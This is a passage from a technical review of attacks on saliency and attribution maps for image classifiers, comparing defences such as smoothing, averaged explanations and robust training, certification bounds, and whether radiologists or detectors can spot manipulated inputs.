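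How strongly a given β smooths a real network depends on the size of the values entering its ReLUs, so β = 1 may not be this drastic for VGG-16. But Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that smoothing does change how gradient maps look. At low β, they look more like those from LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that β-smoothing uses one network to classify and another to explain, which "defeats the purpose of the explanation". This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know what the deployed model relies on. The objection applies less to SmoothGrad, which queries only the original network. However, SmoothGrad describes the network's average behaviour around the image, and it did worst on the feature-removal test in *Rethinking Robustness*.

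Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, show that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to the input. A robustness gain from smoothing is therefore hard to interpret without separately measuring how well the smoothed explanation predicts the original network's behaviour.

Another way to smooth is to learn a single map that holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input. RelEx, from *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, looks for features that are relevant to the decision at all nearby points.

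### Averaging several explanation methods

Averaging the maps from several explanation methods is a defence that leaves the network unchanged. If an attack completely replaces one of three maps and leaves the other two alone, the average moves only a third as far as the replaced map. Rieger and Hansen tested this defence on VGG-16 by averaging the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP, each scaled to sum to 1.

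Their theoretical argument assumes that there is a true map $h^*$. With $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(J)}$ for the maps from $J$ methods and $\bar h$ for their average,

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|h^{(j)} - h^*\|^2 = \|\bar h - h^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|h^{(j)} - \bar h\|^2$$

The average map's error is never larger than the methods' average error, and the difference between the two equals the disagreement between the methods. If an attack moves all the maps to the same false target, averaging doesn't reduce the error, because the methods no longer disagree.

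Whether an attacker can do this is an empirical question. An attack on guided backpropagation alone transferred poorly to LRP, which helps a defender who keeps the explanation method secret. In the harder test, the attacker knew which methods went into the average and in what proportions, and attacked the average directly. The table shows how much closer each map moved to the target, averaged over 100 images:

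| Explanation attacked | Gain in Pearson correlation with the target | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average was harder to manipulate than any single method, but the attack still raised the correlation by 0.54, which is substantial. The attack on the average also changed the image least. Its ℓ2 change was about 30% smaller than in the attack on the gradient and about a third as large as in the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further support for their defence, but it could equally mean that the attack stopped too early. Allowing the attack on the average to change the image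 as much as the others did would show how much of the protection remains.

Rieger and Hansen also tried to blank out a central square of the map. The attack left between 1% and 6% of the square's original score in the maps from single methods, and 14% in the averaged map.

### Changes that are not additive

All these attacks add a perturbation to the pixel values. An attacker can also transform the image, for instance by moving its pixels slightly or remapping its colours. Such changes can be hard to notice even when they are large in the usual norms. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 steps, the largest possible ℓ∞ size.

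Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found that smoothed explanations are robust mainly against additive attacks, and that a combination of additive and non-additive changes can still manipulate them. The smoothed explanations were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others.

Smoothing may therefore force a more visible change on an attacker who only adds a perturbation, but not necessarily on one who can also transform the image. Perturbations and transformations have no common unit, so a single number can't express the extra protection against both.

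### Training the network to have stable maps

Retraining avoids the problem of explaining one network with another, because the map describes the network that makes the predictions. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) points out that a training method doesn't change the explanation method, so integrated gradients keeps its mathematical properties, such as scores that add up to the change in output. But retraining produces a new network, and its maps don't show what the old one relied on.

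Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train a network to have robust integrated gradients. Their objective has the form

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, $\ell(x)$ is the classification loss, $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ attributes the change in loss between $x$ and a nearby input $x'$ to the individual features, and $s$ measures the size of those attributions. If $s$ simply adds them up, the result is $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. With λ = 1, the objective then becomes ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the worst loss within the budget. If $s$ adds absolute values instead, contributions of +3 and −3 count as 6 although they leave the loss unchanged. The objective can therefore penalise changes in attribution that ordinary adversarial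 training ignores.

*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) adds a more direct penalty, $\lambda\,(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)))$, to an existing robust-training loss. To save time, the method can reuse the perturbed image $\tilde x$ that adversarial training already produces. But that image maximises the classification loss, so the network may not train on the perturbation that most changes the map.

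*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* penalises curvature by adding to the loss λ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at each training input. The penalty does not control curvature elsewhere.

#### Widening the gaps between features

Low curvature doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have scores $h_i(x) > h_j(x)$. To first order, the smallest ℓ2 change that swaps them is

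$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{h_i(x) - h_j(x)}{\|\nabla h_i(x) - \nabla h_j(x)\|_2}$$

With a gap of 0.02 and a denominator of 0.1, the attacker needs a change of 0.2. Doubling the gap or halving the denominator doubles the required change. But dividing the class score by 10 also divides both the gap and the curvature by 10, so it lowers a curvature penalty without making the swap harder.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, tried to train with a ratio of this kind, but the training hardly converged. Their method, R2ET, treats the two parts separately:

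$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} \big(h_i(x) - h_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2\, \|H(x)\|_2\Big]$$

The features are sorted by score, so the double sum adds up the gaps between the top $k$ features and all the others. A variant, R2ET-mm, compares only the features closest to the cut-off. Neither method runs an attack during training, so both need much less computation than adversarial training on explanations.

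The test covered three tables about people (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP). The main attack was white-box and shrank the same gaps that R2ET widens, so it was well matched to the defence. These are the top-k overlaps after that attack, in per cent:

| Data set | ℓ2 budget | Normal training | Largest-eigenvalue penalty | Estimated curvature penalty | Trained with softplus | R2ET, gaps only | R2ET |
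|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 1 | 83.0 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 1 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 1 | 59.0 | – | 85.2 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 66.5 | – | 77.1 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 1 | 45.5 | – | 58.2 | 42.5 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP | 1 | 69.4 | – | 75.0 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

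The largest-eigenvalue penalty, from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, raised the overlap on Adult, lowered it on Bank and COMPAS, and took too much computation to use on the other data. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which only reduce curvature are unstable and usually perform badly. That fits the results on the tables about people, but not on the images. On MNIST, the estimated curvature penalty alone produced nearly the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, it did better than R2ET and came within a point of R2ET-mm's 78.0. Widening the gaps helped most on ADHD.

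Training with softplus, the simplest change, beat the full R2ET on all three tables. Unlike β-smoothing, it uses the same softplus network for both the prediction and the attribution map.

On COMPAS, a random shuffle of the feature ranking would leave an average overlap of 50%, because $k$ is 8 and the data has 16 features after conversion. The columns are binary, so a budget of 1 equals flipping one entry. But the attack moves in steps of 0.001 and can spread the change over several columns, producing fractional values that no real row contains. The CIFAR-10 budget is large by comparison. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values shifts each one by about 23 of 255 brightness levels.

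#### The loss in accuracy, and the first swap

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They allowed a robust model's AUC on validation data to fall below that of normal training by at most a set margin, between 0 and 0.02, and picked the model with the most stable explanations among those that qualified. The small loss in AUC is therefore partly a result of this selection. The estimated curvature penalty did best on BP, but its AUC was 4.6% lower than R2ET-mm's. On Bank, even normal training reached an AUC of only 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5), so the gaps-only version of R2ET achieved its perfect overlap there on a weak model.

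The choice of attack made a large difference. On ADHD with normal training, the ranking attack left an overlap of 45.5%, while a second attack, which maximised the squared distance between the maps, left 81.1%. Someone who tested only the second attack would have thought the undefended network fairly robust.

Chen and colleagues also counted the steps until a top-$k$ feature first swapped places with a lower-ranked one. Since each step has a limited size, this count roughly measures how much input change a swap requires. On COMPAS, the count correlated much more strongly with the average gap along the attack's path than with the curvature. On the images and graphs, almost every attack swapped a pair in its first step, which uses about a hundredth of the budget. R2ET limits how many features leave the top $k$ under a larger attack, but a tiny perturbation can still change the top $k$.

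### What adversarial training does to the maps

Ordinary adversarial training, which protects only the prediction, also changes the maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared three versions of each network: normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. For an early layer's output $A$, the block computes

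$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

where $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur and the convolution recombines the blurred channels. The blur stays in place when the network makes predictions, so the prediction and the map come from the same network.

The training budgets were an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the result for normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring:

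| Data set | Accuracy (%) | Instability relative to the output, gradient | Instability relative to the output, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on the first two data sets and by more than 25 on ImageNette, even though the budget there was far smaller. These drops are much larger than the AUC losses Chen and colleagues allowed.

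In return, the maps became more stable, as measured by SSIM, under Gaussian noise that preserved the prediction, and blurring made them more stable still. But the noise was random, not chosen by an attacker. Huang and colleagues' genetic search found far more damage than random sampling did within the same radius, so stability under noise may greatly overstate the change an attacker needs.

The instability scores in the table divide the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, so lower is better. Adversarial training raised them in all six cases. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations more likely to change while the outputs barely move. But adversarial training also makes the outputs less sensitive, which can raise the score even if the map changes no more than before. For an attacker with a limited input budget, the change in the map relative to the input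 matters more, and that improved under noise. Blurring reduced the instability relative to the outputs, but never to the level of normal training.

Their theory bounds how much the gradient of a one-neuron network can change. The features' relative scores can't change in such a network, as in the single-neuron model of Ghorbani and colleagues, so the bound doesn't explain why training stabilises the ranking of features in a larger network.

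The more stable maps were at least as faithful overall. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, the faithfulness score for integrated gradients rose from 0.42 with normal training to 0.49 with adversarial training, with or without blurring. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and to 0.28 with blurring. The scores for adversarial training measure how faithful the maps are to the retrained network rather than the original.

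Sixty-five graduate students with computer vision experience also rated gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a five-point scale, their trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 with normal training to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. However, the more trusted networks were about ten percentage points less accurate.

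## Can a minimum required change be guaranteed?

Researchers can guarantee a minimum required change, but for full-size photographs the guaranteed minimum is roughly a hundred times smaller than the largest change ordinary attacks are allowed to make. Most of the guarantees also apply to a smoothed attribution map instead of the plain one.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest input change needed to manipulate an explanation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The two bounds can be compared only if they refer to the same attribution map, norm and amount of damage to the map.

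For ReLU networks, Lee and colleagues compute the distance from an input to the nearest kink in the network's function. This distance is a guaranteed minimum change, but it is usually tiny. Later methods guarantee a minimum change by allowing small differences in the attribution map, smoothing the map, or both.

### Voting over noisy copies

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, whatever the attribution method:

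1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image and compute the map of the noisy copy.
2. Sparsify the map by marking the top K% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0. The map is now a segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to one of two classes, "important" or "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for $n$ noisy copies and count each pixel's votes.
4. Certify the pixel's class if a statistical test shows that more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies would agree on it. Otherwise, abstain.

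The default settings are σ = 0.15, $n$ = 100 and τ = 0.75, with a permitted error of 0.1%. For a single pixel, the test requires at least 89 of the 100 votes.

The guarantee rests on a lemma that Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) prove in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ puts the pixel in a given class, then

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x+\delta)\big) \;\ge\; \Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

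where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at 0.5, 0.67 at 0.75 and 1.28 at 0.9. The class keeps its majority as long as the right side is positive, which means for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The formula itself can be tight. In the max example at (0.9, 0.1), feature 1 has the larger gradient in 98.8% of noisy copies with σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.57, exactly the distance to the kink (0.8/√2).

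Anani and colleagues use the same formula with the threshold τ in place of each pixel's own $p$. All certified pixels therefore share one radius, 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10 by default, even though for a pixel with $p$ = 0.9, using its own $p$ would give 0.19.

They also state that a certified pixel's output stays the same within the radius, which is slightly too strong. A perturbation within the radius could lower a pixel's share of the votes from 76% to 74%, and the method would then abstain. But the perturbation can't give the other class a majority.

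The table shows how much noise each radius requires for a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Anani and colleagues tested the three smaller radii. The radius in the last row is the ℓ2 size of a dense attack that changes every value by 8/255.

| ℓ2 radius at τ = 0.75 | Noise required, σ | The same ℓ2 size spread over all values, in steps of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
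| 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12.2 | 18 | 8 |

An attacker limited to a radius of 0.10 can change one of the picture's 150,528 values by 25 steps, or about 650 of them by one step each. Changing all of them by one step would exceed that radius. Certifying a radius of 12.2 would require noise 18 times as large as the whole pixel range, which would destroy the picture.

A higher threshold also increases the radius but requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues certified almost nothing, except with two methods whose maps barely depend on the image. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote is not enough for certification, because a pixel with a true share of 95% would get all 100 votes about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error.

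#### How many pixels get a certificate

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that the networks classified with high confidence. The share of certified pixels generally fell as the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.22. For maps computed at the pixels, the share was close to zero for the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient × input. RISE had the highest share and LRP the second highest, and both kept fairly high shares at all three radii tested.

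RISE covers the image with random masks, records the class probability for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. Its maps are therefore coarse averages before any noise is added, which probably explains their stability. They also require a lot of computation. Certifying one photograph with 100 noisy copies and 6,000 masks per map takes 600,000 evaluations of the network.

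A map can have a high share of certified pixels and still be unstable. Suppose noise completely scrambles the ranking and K is 10%. Every pixel then falls outside the top 10% in 90% of the copies, which is above the 75% threshold, so every pixel is certified as unimportant. At K = 50%, no pixel in the same map would be certified. For small K, the share of pixels certified as important is more informative.

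Maps that don't depend on the image can also have high certified shares. When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the last layer with a spatial grid, the gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest certified shares because their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers joined four pictures of different classes into a square and explained one class. The gradient and guided backpropagation did no better than chance, while LRP, RISE and a method that slides a grey patch over the image were nearly perfect at K = 10%.

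### The earlier certificate for top-k overlap

The pixel certificate builds on work by Levine and colleagues, who certified how many of the top $K$ features must stay in the top $K$. Let $s_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest score in the averaged map and ρ the ℓ2 budget. At least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(s_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \;\ge\; s_{[2K-i]}$$

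With $K$ = 100 and $i$ = 80, if fewer than 80 features stayed in the top 100, at least 21 new ones would have entered. At least one of these must have come from below rank 120 and overtaken a feature from the original top 80, which the condition rules out. The factor of 2 is there because one perturbation can lower the higher feature's score and raise the lower one's. With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, no feature with a score of 0.83 or less can overtake one with a score of 0.9.

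Levine and colleagues first tried this on SmoothGrad, with each map scaled to a maximum of 1, and got useless guarantees. With the usual 50 noisy copies, two scores had to differ by 0.79 just to allow for sampling error. Using 8,192 copies reduced that gap to 0.06, but the guarantees were still nearly useless. They then replaced the top scores in each noisy map with 1 and the rest with 0 before averaging. This gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for ρ = 0.03, about 1/400 of the dense attack's 12.2. The guarantees hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

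They also attacked a slightly relaxed version of the method on CIFAR-10 images, because the sparsified map has no usable gradient. The relaxed version resisted much better than SmoothGrad and about as well as a variant that averages squared gradients. Yet the best certificate for that variant on ImageNet guaranteed only 0.02% overlap, so a low certified overlap is poor evidence that a map is easy to manipulate.

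### Certifying the similarity of whole maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the noise uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius $r$ around the input and average the maps. A perturbation moves the ball, so the average can change only through the parts of the old and new balls that don't overlap. If these parts have a total volume of $V_U$, a whole ball has volume $V_S$, and no plain map is longer than $M$, the averaged map $h$ moves by at most $a = M V_U / V_S$. Their theorem concludes that the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is at least

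$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}}$$

This formula can't be right in general, because it corresponds to a move at right angles to $h$, which isn't the worst case. The function $f(x) = |x_1|$ is a counterexample. Its gradient reverses direction at $x_1 = 0$, so two balls that touch there from opposite sides have opposite average gradients, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the formula guarantees at least 0.45. A valid bound is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|^2}$ for $a < \|h\|$, which the same authors used in 2023. The two formulas nearly agree when $a$ is small.

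The certificate requires no particular network architecture, but it has the same size problem as Gaussian noise. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius $r$ share half their volume only if their centres are within about 0.0035$r$ of each other. Matching noise of σ = 0.15 per value requires an $r$ of about 58, so this distance is 0.2. At that distance, $a$ has reached $M$, and the corrected bound guarantees nothing.

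### Bounds for the original network

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bound the gradient without using noise or sampling. They start with a range for each input value, $x_i \pm \varepsilon$, and compute the range of every neuron layer by layer, then do the same for the backward pass that computes the gradient. This gives each gradient entry a range that is certain to contain every value an attacker with that ℓ∞ budget can reach. To rule out a targeted attack, they find the point within these ranges that is closest to the target map and check that it is still too far away for the attack to succeed. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes.

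The ranges can be much too wide. For the max function at (0.6, 0.4), a budget of 0.05 keeps $x_1 - x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the ReLU stays on and the gradient is (1, 0). With a budget of 0.15, the ReLU can switch, and each gradient entry gets a range from 0 to 1. These ranges allow (1, 1), which is impossible because the two entries always add up to 1. Such errors can build up over many layers.

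Wicker and colleagues also train networks to have narrow ranges and report certificates on six data sets, from financial tables to colour medical images. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the strictest training produced a linear classifier. Its gradient is impossible to manipulate, but a straight line can't separate the crescents.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bounds how much a ReLU network's attribution map can change, based on its weights and the number of kinks in its ReLU activations that the input change crosses.

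#### How close attacks come to an estimated limit

In 2023, Wang and Kong estimated the largest possible change in the map from its rate of change at the input. If $H$ is the matrix of the map's derivatives and $\xi_{\max}$ is its largest singular value, then

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon \quad (\ell_2), \qquad \|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}|(HH^\top)_{ij}|} \quad (\ell_\infty)$$

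Both bounds assume that the map changes linearly within the budget, and the calculation uses softplus instead of ReLU. They tested integrated gradients on six robustly trained networks per data set (the ranges below cover all six):

| Data set and budget | Average attacked change, as a share of the bound | Attacked maps outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.05 | 17–45% | 1.3–6.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ2 0.05 | 64–94% | 0–6.2% |
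| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.1 | 9–32% | 0–0.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 45–74% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 21–35% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 42–53% | 0% |

The attacks came close to the bound in several cases, and some exceeded it. The ℓ2 attack was designed to change predictions rather than the map, so a better attack might have exceeded the bound more often. Wang and Kong corrected the ℓ2 bound by measuring how much the map actually changes in the direction that should change it most. None of their more than 10 million attacks exceeded the corrected bound, but measuring one direction doesn't rule out a larger change in another.

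The ℓ∞ result for CIFAR-10 is the most useful in practice, because a budget of 0.1 is about 25 steps, larger than most attacks use. For one network, the attack turned the map by 27° on average, and the bound was 45°. But linearity is hard to assume over such a large budget. Wang and Kong called it a weak assumption in 2023, and in their 2024 paper they called it strict and said that the method doesn't generalise to modern networks.

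### Counting modified features

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give a guarantee in ℓ0, for attacks that change the prediction and try to hide the cause. Their model is an ensemble. A base network classifies many random subsets of the $d$ input features, and the majority label wins. The score of feature $i$ for label $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{a subset votes for } y \;\big|\; \text{it contains feature } i\big)$$

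An attacker can change a subset's vote only if the subset contains a modified feature. Changing the majority therefore tends to raise the scores of the modified features. Wang and Jia calculate how many modified features must end up among the top-scored features, whatever new values the attacker chooses.

For images, each feature was a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, and the explanation showed the top 5% of patches. The table gives the average share of modified patches that the explanation is guaranteed to include:

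| Data set | 1 patch modified | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% |

Five patches contain 980 pixels, and changing them completely can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of up to 54, far beyond the radii of the ℓ2 certificates. But the 64 × 64 corner patch that Subramanya and colleagues kept Grad-CAM from highlighting would overlap 25 such patches.

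The guarantee also requires the ensemble, which receives only 5% of the patches at a time and reached 72%, 94% and 70% accuracy on the three data sets. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that leave the prediction unchanged.

### Certified and attacked sizes

| Certificate | What it limits | Map and model | Norm and tested size | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Any change in the gradient | Plain map, original ReLU network | ℓ2, distance to the nearest kink | Certain |
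| Levine and colleagues | Loss of top-k overlap | Sparsified average, original network | ℓ2, 0.03 on ImageNet | High probability, such as 95% |
| Anani and colleagues | Change in a pixel's majority class | Vote over noisy maps, original network | ℓ2, 0.10–0.22 on ImageNet | 99.9% probability |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | Loss of cosine similarity | Average over a ball, original network | ℓ2, depends on the ball's radius | Certain for the exact average, with the corrected formula |
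| Wicker and colleagues | Range of each gradient entry | Plain map, original network | ℓ∞ | Certain |
| Wang and Kong, 2023 | Length and angle of the change | Plain map, softplus network | ℓ2 up to 0.3, ℓ∞ up to 0.1 | Only if the map is locally linear |
| Wang and Jia | Modified features missing from the top scores | Ensemble's own map | ℓ0, up to 5 patches | 99% probability |

On ImageNet, the dense attack has an ℓ2 size of up to 12.2, which is 55 to 400 times the certified radii. This ratio doesn't measure how loose the certificates are, because the attackers chose their size limits in advance and much smaller perturbations might have worked. They also attacked plain maps, while the ImageNet certificates cover smoothed ones. To narrow the gap, researchers would have to look for the smallest perturbation that changes a certified pixel's majority class in the smoothed map.

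### Guarantees that the prediction survives masking

Some certificates with similar names answer another question. Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, keep only the features that an explanation selects and mask the rest. They call the explanation stable if the prediction stays the same when some of the masked features return. Their smoothed model averages predictions over copies in which each feature survives with probability λ. If the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ on the masked input, the prediction survives the return of any

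$$r \le \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, the limit is 2.8, so any two features can return.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that such guarantees are conservative and apply only to the smoothed model. They instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same when randomly chosen features are restored. For any model, about 150 samples are enough to estimate this share to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence. But even when the share is high, a rare combination of features may still change the prediction.

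Neither guarantee limits how much the attribution map changes when an attacker alters the input. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable in this sense, because no features remain to be added.

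## Can people or software detect the manipulation?

Two radiologists could not reliably tell which of two X-rays had been altered, in what seems to be the only experiment on whether people can see such changes to an input. No published experiment seems to measure how often people distrust a manipulated attribution map, or how often software detects attacks that change the map but not the prediction. For attacks that change the predicted label but keep the map normal, software has detected as many as 99%, but this rate fell to 3% in the same test when the attacker accounted for the detector.

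### Can people see the altered input?

Attack papers usually call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within a budget, because the altered image has a high SSIM, or because the researchers saw nothing wrong with the image. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a tight budget, and Pesce and colleagues plotted SSIM. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023), which recounts the AttaXAI experiments, describes the altered image as "virtually identical" to the original. Yet the typical value in those images had changed by about 10 of 255 steps, or 46 if the inputs ran from 0 to 1.

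A high SSIM doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see, because SSIM is an average over the whole image. A 64 × 64 patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 picture would be obvious, but the SSIM would still be about 0.9 because the rest of the picture is unchanged.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether radiologists could spot altered chest X-rays. They altered some X-rays to move the saliency map towards a square in the top right corner without changing the network's predictions, and others to change the prediction without changing the map. Two radiologists first studied 150 pairs of images with the altered one marked. They then tried to identify the altered image in 270 other pairs, 150 of the first kind and 120 of the second.

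The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right about 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years about 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot and that experience may help. But someone who saw no difference and guessed would be right about 135 times, and usually between 119 and 151 times. The more experienced radiologist's result is therefore consistent with guessing. The other result is far too low for that. If this radiologist had to choose an image every time, picking the original 207 times out of 270 means seeing some difference and misjudging which image it belonged to. (Another possibility is that the radiologists could leave a pair unanswered and that this counted as an error.)

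In practice, a doctor has no original to compare with. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) showed five breast-imaging radiologists mammograms one at a time. An image generator had added cancerous tissue to some and removed it from others, which made a diagnostic network misclassify 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. The radiologists each identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. They also doubted real ones. In a session that, unknown to them, contained only real mammograms, one radiologist recognised just 60% as real. After a training session with 100 examples, two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images.

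These were changes to the anatomy, so the rates don't apply to attacks on attribution maps. But Zhou and colleagues also argue that a radiologist may easily catch ordinary adversarial noise because the resulting diagnosis doesn't fit the picture. A prediction-preserving attack removes this clue, since the diagnosis still fits and only the map is wrong.

### Would anyone distrust the altered map?

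*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) cites a 2022 report that found that user trust after attacks was poorly studied, and this still seems to be true for attribution maps. People in the survey by Kamath and colleagues compared attacked maps with the originals, while those who helped Noppel set thresholds compared attacked maps with the attacker's target. Neither group was asked whether an altered map looked wrong on its own.

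The students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues saw unmanipulated gradient maps without knowing which network had produced each one. On average, they disagreed that the normally trained network's maps made them trust its classification. People who reject strange-looking gradient maps would therefore reject many genuine ones too.

People can also trust explanations too much. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) warns that users tend to do this even when the explanations are wrong, and recommends objective tests of agreement over ratings. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies another kind of explanation, but its design could be adapted to attribution maps. Participants rate their trust in an AI system that either gives a correct answer with a valid explanation or justifies a wrong answer in the same format. For maps, the answer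 would have to be correct in both conditions, so that only the explanation differs.

The result would depend heavily on the attacker's target map. A map that spells out a sentence is obviously manipulated. Noppel recommends using the map of another ordinary image as the target because such a map is sure to be plausible, but it is plausible only when viewed without the input image. The outline of a cat doesn't fit over a picture of a dog. To avoid suspicion, an attacker needs a wrong map that still fits the image, such as one that highlights a different piece of tissue on the same slide. Restricting the attacker to such maps can only raise the smallest sufficient perturbation.

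### Catching ordinary attacks with attribution maps

Most work on detection uses attribution maps to expose ordinary adversarial inputs, which make the network predict a wrong label. *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues, 2017) proposed comparing the map with the predicted label. If the network predicts "fish" and the map highlights a monkey's face, the input is suspicious.

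Later detectors automate the comparison. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), a survey, describes classifiers that learn to distinguish the maps of clean inputs from those of attacked inputs. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) masks the highest-scored features step by step. A clean image's label tends to stay the same, while an attacked image's wrong label often depends on a few features and changes when they are masked.

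*SoK* (2022) uses the spread of the attribution scores to look for manipulation. For MNIST digits, one rule flags an image if the median absolute deviation of its scores is above 0.011. For a different set of images, the rule flags values below 0.75. A defender would therefore have to work out both the threshold and the direction of the test for each kind of data.

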